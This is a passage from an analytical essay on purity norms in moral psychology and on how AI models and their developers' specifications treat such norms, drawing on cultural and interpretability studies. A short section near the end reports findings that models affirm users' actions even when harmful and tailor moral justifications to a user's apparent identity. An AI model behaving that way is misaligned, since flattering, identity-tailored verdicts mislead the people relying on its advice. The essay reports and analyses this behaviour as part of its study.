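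That last result depends on which stories are used. Rottman and Young's participants rated the purity stories as more impure than the harm stories (70 against 51), and ratings of harm and impurity were almost uncorrelated across the 16 stories. Either group of researchers could have chosen stories that happened to suit their theory. But people can at least tell harm and impurity apart when the examples are clear enough.

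A correlation also can't show which judgment came first. Haidt suggested that people condemn an act and then look for a victim, and Gray's experiment with the Bible is compatible with that order. Participants may have seen suffering everywhere because they had just read about something they thought wrong.

### Conservatives and liberals on intrinsic harm

Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, tried to reconcile Turiel with Haidt. He proposed that Turiel was right that people believe the acts they regard as immoral are wrong everywhere and harmful in themselves, and that Haidt was right that people disagree about which acts are immoral. Three studies with about 250 Americans each supported this. Conservatives, and people who did worse on tests of analytic thinking, were more likely to see violations of loyalty, authority and purity as wrong, both in their own culture and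 in others, and as intrinsically harmful.

This fits Gray and Schein's theory, since the people who moralized these acts were also the ones who saw harm in them. Landy's average ratings fit it less well. On nine-point scales in his third study, participants rated purity violations as slightly more wrong than care violations (5.7 against 5.3), but less intrinsically harmful (4.9 against 5.8). If perceived harm alone determined how wrong an act seemed, the violations rated more wrong should also have been rated more harmful. Gray and Schein could reply that Landy asked about harm that doesn't depend on local norms, which is narrower than the harm they have in mind. They may be right, but this reply makes their theory harder to test, because it removes one of the few ways of measuring harm separately from wrongness.

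### Nine meanings of "purity"

Gray and colleagues also doubt that "purity" refers to any one thing. They collected 158 papers from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity and sorted the definitions into about nine meanings. Most papers used several of them.

| Meaning | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what disgusts people | 137 | Whether someone did something disgusting |
| Avoiding germs and contamination | 129 | Eating rotten meat |
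| Chastity and sexual taboos | 124 | Incest |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | Whether someone did something unnatural |
| Respecting God | 81 | Following religious beliefs |
| Protecting the soul | 79 | Signing a paper that sells one's soul |
| Self-control | 40 | Whether someone could control their desires |
| Not being immoral in general | 37 | Lying or gossiping |
| Keeping one's thoughts pure | 24 | Meditating to clear the mind of impure thoughts |

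Only six of the 158 papers gave purity a single meaning. In 116, the researchers defined purity one way but measured it at least partly in another, for example by writing about the soul and then asking about germs. Their stories included people who wore unmatched clothes on purpose or kept an untidy home.

According to the review, this is because researchers have understood purity by what it is not. Three-quarters of the papers defined purity by contrasting it with harm, explicitly or implicitly. "Not harm" picks out a category as poorly as "not a cat" picks out a kind of animal. This kind of definition also protects theories from failure, because a researcher whose prediction about purity fails for sexual taboos can try again with germs.

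*Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* (Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues, 2022) supports the same conclusion with four studies of Americans, using purity stories from earlier research. The studies separated stories about health, such as eating putrid food, from stories about religious or symbolic offences, such as desecrating sacred books. Participants found the health stories more "gross" but the others more "disgusting" and more likely to taint the soul. Acts that harmed other people scored higher than either group of stories on disgust and tainting the soul, the supposed marks of impurity. Participants also judged most of the purity violations only slightly immoral, if immoral at all. That finding is weak evidence about devout communities, but it is a reason for caution about American studies in which the researchers assumed that everyone regarded the acts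 as moral violations.

The exact count of nine isn't important, and Gray and colleagues accept that someone else might count differently. They also aren't neutral judges, since they hold the rival theory. But they published the definitions for others to check, and the variety is hard to deny. This variety is a strong argument against a single psychological mechanism for purity, and a weaker one against the idea that people can condemn defilement for its own sake. A psychologist who uses "purity" only for rules against defilement and desecration can exclude untidy homes and mismatched clothes, but still has to explain why people object to fouling a temple.

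### The defenders' answers

Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied to an earlier round of these criticisms on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They argued, among other things, that Gray and Schein attack a theory nobody holds, in which each foundation is a fully separate mental unit and any sign of harm in a purity judgment counts against the theory. Haidt and Joseph had claimed only that people are prepared in advance to find certain concerns easy to moralize, which is consistent with a person seeing both harm and degradation in the same act.

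They also think that Gray and Schein switch between an ambitious claim, that all morality reduces to harm, and a modest one, that people mention harm more often or think of it more readily than anything else. Gray and Schein's experiments support the modest claim, which Haidt and his colleagues accept. They agree that harm is the most common moral concern in the West and perhaps elsewhere, and that people tend to imagine a victim when none is obvious.

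The reply is especially strong on politics. Schein and Gray had reported seven studies in which liberals and conservatives mostly judged alike, and concluded that everyone shares a morality based on harm. But their samples had between 79 and 111 people, and they counted moderates as conservatives, both of which make a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

Finally, Haidt and colleagues argue that the perceived-harm theory may just replace the question of why people condemn an act with the question of why they see harm in it. If conservatives condemn a private flag-burning because they see harm in it and liberals don't, the theory still has to explain why only conservatives see it. If the reason is that they hold the flag sacred, then the concern with sacredness explains their judgment, and the perceived harm is a result of that concern. Gray and colleagues would answer that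 the difference comes from beliefs about the world, such as the belief that people have souls. This works for the Brahmans' mourning diet, which involves a specific belief about what happens to the dead, but less well for the flag, because few people believe that a flag can suffer.

Both theories rely on a term that can be too broad. "Purity" has covered too many different things, and "harm" also becomes very broad once it includes offence to God, spiritual damage and the decline of society. Most of the evidence fits the view that people who condemn impurity usually perceive some harm in it, although a minority seem to object even when they don't.

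### Purity as training in self-control

Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard have proposed a different explanation for one large group of purity norms, those against lust, drunkenness and other bodily pleasures. DiMaggio and colleagues summarise it in a commentary on their work. The argument has three steps:

1. Cooperation requires self-control. A person must resist temptation in order to repay a favour or leave a neighbour's property alone.
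2. People believe that indulging in bodily pleasures weakens self-control, and that restraint strengthens it.
3. They therefore condemn indulgence as a threat to cooperation, even when a particular act hurts nobody.

On this view, a villager who disapproves of a man's drinking worries that he won't pay his debts. The view doesn't assume a special sense of purity, and it explains why puritanical rules cover acts as different as gluttony and masturbation. It may even apply to the widow in Bhubaneswar, whose neighbours believed fish would inflame her sexual desire.

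DiMaggio and colleagues think concern about self-control explains only some purity norms. Rolling in urine is disgusting, they argue, but nobody thinks it makes a person less likely to repay a loan. They say the same about a Hindu mourner who eats chicken. That example is less convincing, because giving up meat during mourning takes restraint. But rules about who may touch a sacred object or enter a shrine have no obvious connection with self-control. DiMaggio and colleagues would count the loss of self-control that puritans worry about as another abstract harm, since an undisciplined population would eventually hurt the people who depend on it.

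### Which view makes the criterion parochial?

Moral foundations theory supports the charge of parochialism most directly. If purity is a separate moral concern, a psychologist who limits morality to harm, justice and rights has described what educated Westerners emphasise and left out a concern that matters a great deal in Egypt or Morocco. That psychologist would also have left out loyalty and authority.

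If purity is perceived harm, the harm criterion can be true of everyone. It becomes parochial only when the person applying it counts just the harms that secular people recognise. A researcher makes this mistake if they accept that smoking damages the lungs but ignore a believer's fear for his father's soul.

The self-control account has a similar implication for rules about drink and sex. A secular observer may class these rules as matters of personal taste because the drinker hurts only himself, and so miss that his neighbours expect him to cheat others later. But the observer can dispute that expectation, because whether people who drink are less reliable is a factual question and evidence could show that the neighbours are wrong.

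The three views give different explanations of why a believer's judgment about purity is moral, but none supports treating purity norms in general as mere conventions. A particular rule may still be a convention for a particular person.

Gray's review also argues that moral foundations theory is itself parochial. Western psychologists put incest, eating chicken while in mourning and selling one's soul in one category largely because they saw no victim in any of them. A Brahman who believes that eating the chicken delays his dead father's rebirth would see a victim, and would have no reason to group that act with the other two. The "purity" foundation was meant to correct a narrow Western view of morality, but its boundaries may depend on equally Western assumptions about what counts as harm.

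## Do today's AI systems treat purity norms as convention?

A language model that treated purity norms as conventions would answer that the widow may eat fish if her priest allows it, and that a widow abroad may eat it if people there don't mind. There is some reason to suspect that models do this, since many leading AI companies are American and the educated Americans in Haidt's interviews moralized private defilement least. Recent studies don't settle whether they do, because they measure how models represent purity or how well models predict opinion in other countries. A model could do well or badly on either measure and still answer that the rule about fish holds everywhere.

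### What the developers' documents say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains root-level rules, which users and developers cannot override, and red-line principles on human safety and human rights. It also contains defaults, which users or developers can change.

Turiel's question about authority fits this arrangement well. A developer's permission makes it all right for the assistant to depart from a default, but not from a root-level rule. The red lines concern safety and rights, two of the subjects that Turiel reserves for morality. But these rules govern what the assistant does, not how it should classify other people's actions. A model that lets developers change its defaults could still answer that adultery is wrong in every country.

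The rules on sexual content show how hard it is to infer a moral view from a restriction. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of the Spec in 2024, which included a rule against "NSFW (not safe for work) content". Nearby rules required the assistant to obey the law, protect people's privacy and avoid providing dangerous information. Judging by its wording alone, the ban on sexual content could be meant to prevent harm, satisfy the law or spare people embarrassment at the office.

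Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* reproduces a short list of objectives from the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec. The list put considering potential benefits and harms under the objective of benefiting humanity, and the instruction to "respect social norms and applicable law" under the objective of reflecting well on OpenAI. This is fairly close to Turiel's division between morality and convention, because an assistant that follows a norm to protect its maker's reputation is responding to what people expect. The objectives didn't specify which purity norms, if any, counted as social norms.

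OpenAI heavily revised its Model Spec in February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it announced that people should be free to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how the new version treated erotica and gore as sensitive content that the assistant could produce in some contexts. Harm had become the main justification for restrictions in general, but it still isn't obvious that harm explains why a model may write a sex scene in one setting and not in another.

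OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in an update of August 18, 2026, which cover how assistants should relate to teenagers, how they should handle false or unsupported premises, and how clearly they should describe their own abilities. None of these is a rule about what counts as moral, but the guidance on premises could still affect how assistants answer questions about purity norms. If the nephew writes that his aunt's diet is hurting his dead uncle's spirit, he is making an informational assumption in Turiel's sense. Whether the assistant treats it as an unsupported premise could affect the answer more than any definition of morality would.

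Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote with contributions from several Claude models, relies less on rules and more on cultivating good values and judgment. Anthropic explains that by "good values" it doesn't mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". In its summary of the document, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful", but the main text has "inappropriately dangerous or harmful". Desecrating a shrine in private could be inappropriate without being dangerous or harmful, so the summary allows for an objection that the main text seems to leave out. A single adverb is weak evidence, though, and "good values" might include reverence.

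*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's hope that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude's conduct sensible and "culturally savvy". Anthropic adds that it cares less about Claude's ethical theorizing than its ethical practice. Meeting this hope would require an answer that a Brahman in Bhubaneswar would recognise as reasonable, but it wouldn't settle whether the rule about fish is moral or conventional.

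### Reticence and personal choice are not convention

Lawfare interprets Claude's constitution as a form of political liberalism in the style of John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. Part of this approach is reticence: Claude should present balanced perspectives rather than argue for one side. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level.

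A devout user may feel insulted when an assistant won't confirm something that seems obvious to him. But declining to judge a rule is different from calling it a convention. An assistant can refuse to take sides on abortion without implying that abortion is a matter of etiquette, since both sides agree that the question is moral. From a balanced answer about the widow, a researcher learns only that the assistant treats the rule as contested.

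Respect for individual choice is also easy to mistake for relativism about custom. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. An assistant that extends this attitude to the aunt will naturally answer that her diet is her own decision. That answer denies that the community's rule binds her at all, whereas treating the rule as a convention would imply that breaking it is wrong wherever it is in force.

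The worry in *Lawfare* is mostly about personal choice. Many ethical traditions put family, community or harmony before individual autonomy, and *Lawfare* asks how well a framework built on Western philosophy suits users all over the world. It also quotes Anthropic's admission that the framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". These passages give some support to the claim that AI companies favour autonomy over purity, but not to the more specific charge that the companies classify purity norms as conventions.

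The documents also don't reliably show how the models behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star", and OpenAI built tests to measure how well its models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution.

### Does training remove the difference between purity and convention?

Most large models are trained in two broad stages. The developer first trains a base model to predict text, mainly from the internet, and then tunes it to follow instructions and match raters' preferences. Any influence the raters have on how the model treats purity norms should therefore appear in the second stage.

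*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others that compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models tuned with human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, which is some evidence that the raters share that outlook. Such people resemble the students in Philadelphia, who mostly tolerated Haidt's harmless acts. But the polls covered public opinion in general, so the resemblance is only a reason to check whether the tuning affects models' judgments about purity.

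Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for one inside the models. They studied seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Their work is especially relevant because they included breaches of ordinary social norms as a comparison, and based that category on Turiel's distinction. They proceeded as follows:

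1. They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and about 200 more for social norms. They started from an existing set of vignettes and expanded it with another language model, and people checked the results.
2. They ran each scenario through a model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text.
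3. For each foundation, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average for the comparison scenarios. With social norms as the comparison, the purity direction is *v = mean(purity) − mean(social norms)*. A scenario that lies far along *v* resembles the purity examples more than the breaches of convention.
4. They took posts from the website Reddit that people had labelled by moral foundation, and measured how far along each direction the posts fell.

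In every base model, the labelled posts differed detectably from the comparison for all five foundations. Yu and colleagues measured the gap relative to the spread of the scores, and it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The largest gap was for purity, in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Even at that size, the scores overlap considerably, and the researchers used whichever layer showed the biggest gap. Still, the models had learned some difference between purity and ordinary social norms from predicting text alone.

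Instruction tuning, the second stage of training, did not consistently erase this difference. The gap for purity grew by 0.25 in the Mistral model. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, all five gaps shrank, not just the one for purity. The larger Llama model hardly changed in this respect, but both Llama models became more consistent across layers. The morally labelled posts fell on the wrong side of the social-norm baseline in a quarter to a third of the layers before instruction tuning and in only 3% or 4% afterwards.

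These results count against the idea that Western raters simply train purity out of a model. They don't show that the models treat purity norms as moral, because the scenarios differ in topic as well as in moral status. Stories about purity presumably involve more sex and bodily filth than stories about bad manners, and a language model would separate those subjects even if it treated both sets of rules as customs. A stronger test would build the direction from rules on the same topic, such as a dress rule that people think holds everywhere and one that a school principal could change, and then check where purity norms fall along it.

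The same problem affects Yu and colleagues' broader argument that the separation between foundations supports Haidt's pluralism over Gray and Schein's view that all moral judgment involves perceived harm. Gray and Schein can accept that stories about incest differ from stories about assault. They claim that people see harm in both, and a model could represent two kinds of harm in different directions.

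Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions influence what a model does. They added a foundation's direction to the model's activations while it answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell when they subtracted it. The directions are therefore related to how these models answer questions about morality. But the questionnaire has no question about whether a priest could permit the act, so a model with a higher purity score could be treating the norm as moral, as conventional or as binding on members only.

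### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Critics can mean several things by "bias against purity", and each needs its own test. The answers in this table are invented examples.

| Finding about a model | An answer that would suggest it | The test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It gives purity little weight | "Fouling a temple is slightly wrong, but lying is much worse" | Compare its ratings of impure and harmful acts |
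| It predicts other societies' views badly | "Most Egyptians see nothing wrong with drinking" | Compare its estimates with surveys in Egypt |
| It classifies purity norms as conventions | "Fouling a temple is fine if the monks allow it" | Ask both of Turiel's questions |

A model can have any of these faults without the others. It could accurately predict how many Egyptians condemn alcohol and still describe the rule to an Egyptian as only a custom. It could also rate fouling a temple as a very minor wrong, yet treat it as wrong in every country, even if the monks allowed it. Most of the recent evidence about models in different cultures concerns how well they predict people's views.

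### Sex, alcohol and divorce by country

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested about 20 models against two international surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries to rate how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour were, from 1 to 10. The Pew Research Center asked people in 39 countries whether eight kinds of behaviour were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The topics included alcohol, divorce, contraception and casual sex. The survey answers don't record people's reasons, so they don't show whether disapproval of any of these is a purity norm.

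For most of the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two sentences that differed only in the judgment, such as "In Egypt, drinking alcohol is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". They asked GPT-4o and its smaller version directly for a number. They correlated the models' scores with the survey results.

GPT-4o scored 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on Pew's survey. Google's much smaller Gemma model scored 0.44 and 0.57. Larger models didn't always score higher. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored close to zero on both surveys, and an older one scored −0.33 and −0.60. These models are all old now, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

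Even the good correlations are less impressive than they look, because they cover many topics at once and people in most countries disapprove of stealing more than of divorce. A model could achieve a respectable correlation by learning only this shared ranking and nothing about how Egypt differs from Sweden.

Mohammadi and colleagues also report how far the models' scores were from the survey scores on each topic. Scores run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible error is 2.

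| Topic | Average error across models |
|---|---|
| Divorce | 0.39 and 0.43 (two versions) |
| Casual sex | 0.41 |
| Drinking alcohol | 0.48 |
| Using contraceptives | 0.51 |
| Abortion | 0.60 |
| Homosexuality | 0.61 |
| A man beating his wife | 0.78 |
| Stealing property | 0.84 |
| Political violence | 0.95 |

On average, the models predicted opinions about casual sex and alcohol better than opinions about stealing and wife-beating, which is surprising if you expect models to understand harm well and purity badly. The explanation may be statistical. People almost everywhere condemn theft, so its survey score is probably close to −1, and a middling answer will be far off. Opinion about divorce is more mixed, so the same answer will be closer. The averages also include very weak models such as GPT-2.

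The handling of missing answers adds another distortion. In the World Values Survey data, the researchers replaced refusals and "don't know" with 0 before averaging, although the scale starts at 1. A person who refused to answer therefore counted as more disapproving than one who answered "never justifiable". If people in some countries are more reluctant to answer questions about sex, those countries will look stricter than they are.

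Pew's third option, "not a moral issue", bears more directly on classification than anything else in either survey, but Mohammadi and colleagues coded it as 0, together with "depends on the situation" and refusals. A country where half the people call alcohol acceptable and half call it unacceptable would average 0, and so would a country where everyone thinks drinking isn't a moral issue. The scores therefore don't distinguish disagreement about a moral question from agreement that the question isn't moral.

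Researchers could fix this by giving models all three answer options and comparing the predicted percentages with Pew's. If a model predicted that far more Egyptians would answer "not a moral issue" than actually do, it would be misjudging which issues Egyptians consider moral, not just how strictly they judge them. The comparison still wouldn't show how the model itself classifies those issues.

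A companion paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), found much worse results, now mainly of historical interest, for five older models with fewer than a billion parameters each. On the World Values Survey topics, the models' scores varied far less than the survey answers did. The models also rated the behaviours acceptable on average, whereas people around the world had mostly disapproved.

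### Sanctity for Hindus, care for Christians

To study cultural difference, Howard and colleagues gave six image-processing models pictures of the same person in different surroundings, such as a church, a mosque, a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. They asked for the person's moral, ethical and political values and collected 4.8 million answers, including those from several additional models. They then used another language model, GPT-5.4, to sort the values by moral foundation.

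One of the Qwen models guessed more values related to care when the person was in a church, and relatively more related to loyalty and sanctity when the same person was in a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. Gemma and InternVL models also varied their answers substantially between settings. Molmo and LLaVA hardly varied theirs, although they could identify the religious setting more than half the time. A newer Gemma model refused to guess people's values in over 90% of cases.

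The Qwen model evidently included purity when asked about a worshipper's values. This is some evidence that models can recognise purity as a moral concern, but the model was attributing those values to someone else.

The contrast between church and temple also looks too neat. Howard and colleagues cite research that found more purity language in conservative Baptist sermons than in liberal Unitarian ones. Their method exaggerates contrasts because, for this comparison, they kept only the values that a model gave in one setting and no other. If the model had listed "reverence" in both the church and the temple, they would have dropped it. The result therefore shows only the values distinctive to each setting, not all those the model attributed to the worshipper.

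Stereotyping could be as much of a problem as neglect for someone like the nephew. A model that links Hindus with purity may respond as if his aunt accepts the rule about fish, even though she eats fish, which suggests that she might not. Wainryb objects that cultural psychologists treat a culture as if it had a single point of view, and the same objection applies here.

### The same story in English and Chinese

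A user's language can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, give the example of wealthy parents who won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. One model's answer condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

Such a change could come from the language of the story or from the language in which the model writes out its reasoning. Li and colleagues separated the two by mixing languages, for instance by giving the model an English story and telling it to reason in Chinese. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. They tested 13 models, nine of them in every combination of languages.

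Changing the language a model reasoned in shifted how often it judged someone to be in the wrong by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. Models were usually more lenient when both were in Chinese, but they were lenient in English as well. On the Reddit dilemmas, for example, models blamed the person telling the story 40% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the forum's users.

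Li and colleagues had five language models score how prominent each moral foundation was in each story, then used regression to estimate how strongly each foundation predicted a model's verdict. Care and harm predicted the verdicts best. The stories were about conflicts between people, where harm is likely to matter most, so this result may reflect the choice of stories rather than a tendency to give purity less weight. The order of the foundations stayed much the same across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. The languages differed mainly in how severely the models judged.

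The role of purity depended more on the language of the story than on the language of the reasoning. Li and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, because people and models often disagreed about how much a story involved purity. In a check of 40 difficult cases, one measure of agreement on purity ranged from slightly worse than chance to fairly good, depending on the annotator and model. People also found purity the hardest foundation to score. This is to be expected if Gray and colleagues are right that researchers use the word for about nine different things.

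A verdict that changes with the language doesn't show that the model treats morality as dependent on culture. The story takes place in the same family in both versions, so a consistent relativist would give the same verdict in either language. The Chinese explanations were also only about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning may lead to more lenient verdicts. Li and colleagues point out that bilingual people also tend to make different moral judgments in a foreign language, which doesn't show that they regard all morality as convention.

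The study covers only English and Chinese, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if the nephew wrote in Odia, but it is a reason to check. A company that tested its model's answers about widows only in English could miss a difference that matters to the families most likely to ask.

### Why a questionnaire score doesn't predict advice

A model that scores low on the purity items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire might still take the nephew's worry about the fish seriously. The questionnaire presents general statements about disgust or chastity, while the nephew asks about a particular woman, in a message that also reveals something about himself.

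Two earlier studies cited by Yu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the score would carry over. A 2024 study found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse and their judgments about concrete cases. In a 2022 study of "moral mimicry", models adapted their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity. A model with a low purity score might therefore explain to a nephew why his aunt is in the wrong if he sounds devout, and why she isn't if he sounds secular.

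Models also tend to side with the person who is asking. Li and colleagues connect the leniency in their results with other findings that models affirm what users have done, even when it was harmful. If so, a model might tell the aunt that she has done nothing wrong and tell the nephew that his concern about the same meal is justified, and neither answer would reveal a settled view about purity.

None of these studies put both of Turiel's questions to a model. Yu and colleagues come closest. They compare purity norms with conventional ones, but they look at how a model represents two sets of stories rather than whether it says an authority could permit the acts. A direct test could include a punch and a school uniform as checks, ask separately whether a priest could permit an act and whether God could, and ask separately about Hindu and Christian widows. The researcher would then compare the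 answers with the model's advice to the aunt and the nephew, in English and in Odia.

The test should also offer "it is her own choice" as an answer separate from "it depends on local custom", because Shweder's Hyde Park participants seem to have regarded the widow's diet as a private matter.

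## Is treating purity norms as convention itself a moral stance?

Suppose a designer builds an assistant to treat the rule about the widow's fish as a local custom. The designer may see this as staying out of a religious argument, but the widow's neighbours may think the designer has taken a side against them. Who is right depends on what the assistant tells people.

### The argument in five steps

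The neighbours' complaint can take the form of a numbered argument:

1. A designer who leaves a purity norm to local custom treats its force as dependent on agreement.
2. Many people who follow the norm believe that its force does not depend on agreement.
3. The designer therefore implies that these people are wrong about the norm.
4. Whether a norm binds people regardless of what they agree to is a moral question.
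5. The designer therefore contradicts these people on a moral question.

Step 1 is true of an assistant that tells the nephew his aunt does nothing wrong if her neighbours no longer mind, but not of one that describes what her community expects without adding a verdict.

Step 2 is true of some believers and some norms. It seems to fit the Brahmans in Bhubaneswar, but not the Catholics in Nucci's interviews who thought the Pope could lift rules about sex. Norms that bind only members need particular care. A Hindu neighbour may not object if the assistant tells him that the rule about fish depends on the widow's religion, but the assistant contradicts him if it says that the rule depends on what her community decides. The two answers sound alike, so a designer who wants to respect believers could easily choose the wrong one.

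Step 3 follows from the first two, but if Turiel is right about the widow, the neighbours and the designer may disagree only about whether her husband's spirit exists, and not about morality. That would weaken step 5, but the designer still wouldn't be neutral, because denying that spirits exist takes a side on a religious question.

The objection that classifying rules is a job for psychologists does not defeat step 4. As Frankena's distinction implies, a psychologist who reports that people regard a rule as conventional does not make a moral claim. But an assistant that tells the nephew the rule holds only while the neighbours support it does make one, because it is telling him when his aunt may eat fish. Saying that slavery was wrong only where people disapproved of it would also be a moral claim, and a terrible one. The same claim about fish is a moral claim too, though it may be true.

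The argument therefore succeeds against an assistant that calls the rule a convention. It fails, as it stands, against one that declines to judge.

### Can a designer decline to judge?

Political philosophers have long debated a similar question about governments. Many liberals, including John Rawls and Charles Larmore, defend a requirement of public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the rules of our common life must be justifiable, in some sense, to everyone they are supposed to have authority over. Supporters often derive it from the idea that people are free and equal, so nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority.

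In *Respect for Persons*, Larmore (2005) describes political liberalism as the view that many of our deepest moral convictions, however vital elsewhere, don't belong in the principles that govern citizens' relations with each other, though he still calls them moral convictions. A government that accepts this view may refuse to ban pork without holding that pork is a matter of taste, and the minister who drafts the policy may keep kosher. A designer can likewise separate a policy from a moral verdict by instructing an assistant not to rule on religious diets because its users disagree about them.

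Such a policy can still affect believers unequally. *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes neutrality as a limit on the reasons for a policy from neutrality in its effects. If a teenager in a devout family keeps hearing an assistant discuss the family's diet as an open question, she may come to take the diet less seriously. The designer's reasons could be neutral even though the result favoured one side.

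*Religion in the Public Square* (2007) explains that Rawls welcomed religious appeals in politics, such as Martin Luther King's quotations from the Hebrew prophets, on the condition that the speaker can also give public reasons for the same conclusion. Those reasons can form a separate argument, so the speaker doesn't have to translate the religious reason into secular terms.

This condition is easier to meet for some norms than for others. King had plenty of secular arguments against segregation, but someone who thinks that eating fish defiles a widow may have none, because defilement is the whole objection. A rule that never mentions purity can therefore exclude purity norms more often than religious norms about harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes what it calls the standard view, in which some secular reasons can justify coercion by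 themselves but no religious reason can.

Religious critics think this shows that liberal neutrality is itself a moral stance. An article in Public Discourse claims that Rawls's supposed neutrality "is not actual neutrality at all", because it moves politics in a definite direction. Mulhall, in *decay prone*, a review of Martha Nussbaum's book on disgust and the law, describes a related suspicion about liberalism. A state that stays neutral so that people can choose how to live seems to assume that choosing for oneself is the best way to live. If so, its neutrality expresses "a partisan moral stance". He adds that critics have not found this suspicion easy to put into words.

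Larmore would accept part of the criticism. He holds that political liberalism must have a moral basis, which he finds in respect for persons. He made a similar point against John Stuart Mill, and *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains it by distinguishing two levels of neutrality. Mill's principles are neutral at the first level because they don't favour any one way of life. But on Larmore's reading, they are not neutral at the second, since Mill defended them by appealing to the value of individuality, which many people dispute. Feltham's doctoral thesis on neutrality goes further, arguing that neutrality cannot be a guiding ideal because we need other values to decide when and how to be neutral.

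A designer who declines to judge whether eating fish is wrong has therefore still taken a moral position on how to treat people who disagree about it. This is better than calling the rule a convention, because a devout Brahman could agree that a machine should not lecture strangers about their diet, but could not agree that the dietary rule is only a custom.

The analogy with government also has a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* notes that Larmore and Rawls both connect the demand for justification with coercion, and an assistant that advises the nephew doesn't coerce anyone. *From Neutrality to Civility* describes a version of liberalism in which neutrality applies only to what the state does, and citizens may deliberate about morality as fully as they like. The nephew's conversation about his aunt looks more like this kind of deliberation than like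 legislation. A company whose product advises millions of people may have other reasons to be careful, such as its influence, but it can't simply rely on the argument from coercion.

### When harm rules bind everyone and purity rules don't

Critics of the designer have a better argument than the general complaint about liberalism. A user might ask about a man who kicks a sleeping dog, and the assistant might reply that he did something wrong. If the user then asks about the widow, the assistant might reply that orthodox Hindu tradition forbids widows to eat fish. It would then have endorsed the rule about the dog but only reported the rule about the fish, and nobody suggests that it should attribute the rule about the dog to the liberal tradition.

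Each answer might be reasonable by itself, but the problem is how the assistant selects which rules to judge. If it withholds judgment only when a rule has nothing to do with harm or rights, then the designer has applied the harm-and-rights criterion, regardless of any claim to neutrality in the policy document.

The designer could reply that agreement explains the difference. Brahmans and Chicagoans both condemned the man who kicked the dog, but only the Brahmans condemned the widow, so the assistant speaks plainly about the first case and carefully about the second. This would be a good reply if the designer applied it consistently. Two awkward cases can show whether that is so:

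- Participants in Bhubaneswar thought a husband could beat a wife who went to a film without permission, and participants in Hyde Park did not. A designer who relied on agreement would have the assistant report that traditions differ.
- People in most societies condemn sex between adult siblings, even when both consent. A designer who relied on agreement would have the assistant say that it is wrong.

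Most designers would probably want the assistant to condemn the beating without qualification. If they also want it to treat the siblings' case as a matter of cultural difference or private choice, they are relying on harm and rights rather than on agreement. That may be right, but they can no longer say they have no moral view about purity and are only staying out of disputes.

### What people moralize and what is right

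A designer might answer that a rule does not become correct because many people moralize it. This is true, but researchers on purity have sometimes ignored it. *Haidt et al.’s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) points out that Haidt and his colleagues usually present their claims as descriptions but sometimes draw conclusions about what people ought to moralize. Haidt wrote in 2012, for example, that anyone who wants all societies to use one particular set of moral foundations "is a fundamentalist of one sort or another". Some philosophers similarly argue that an ethics built only on harm is illegitimate because people moralize more than harm.

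The paper's main objection is that the evidence is weaker than these writers assume. But even perfect evidence wouldn't establish the conclusion, just as a survey in Orissa couldn't show that it is wrong to touch someone of lower caste. The essay in Items & Issues defends the concept of culture against its critics, but accepts that nothing in the concept implies that what a people values is really valuable.

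However, the reply doesn't refute the numbered argument, which concludes that the designer has taken a side, not that it's the wrong side. And if the beliefs of Brahmans can't make the widow's meal wrong, the indifference of Chicagoans can't make it permissible either.

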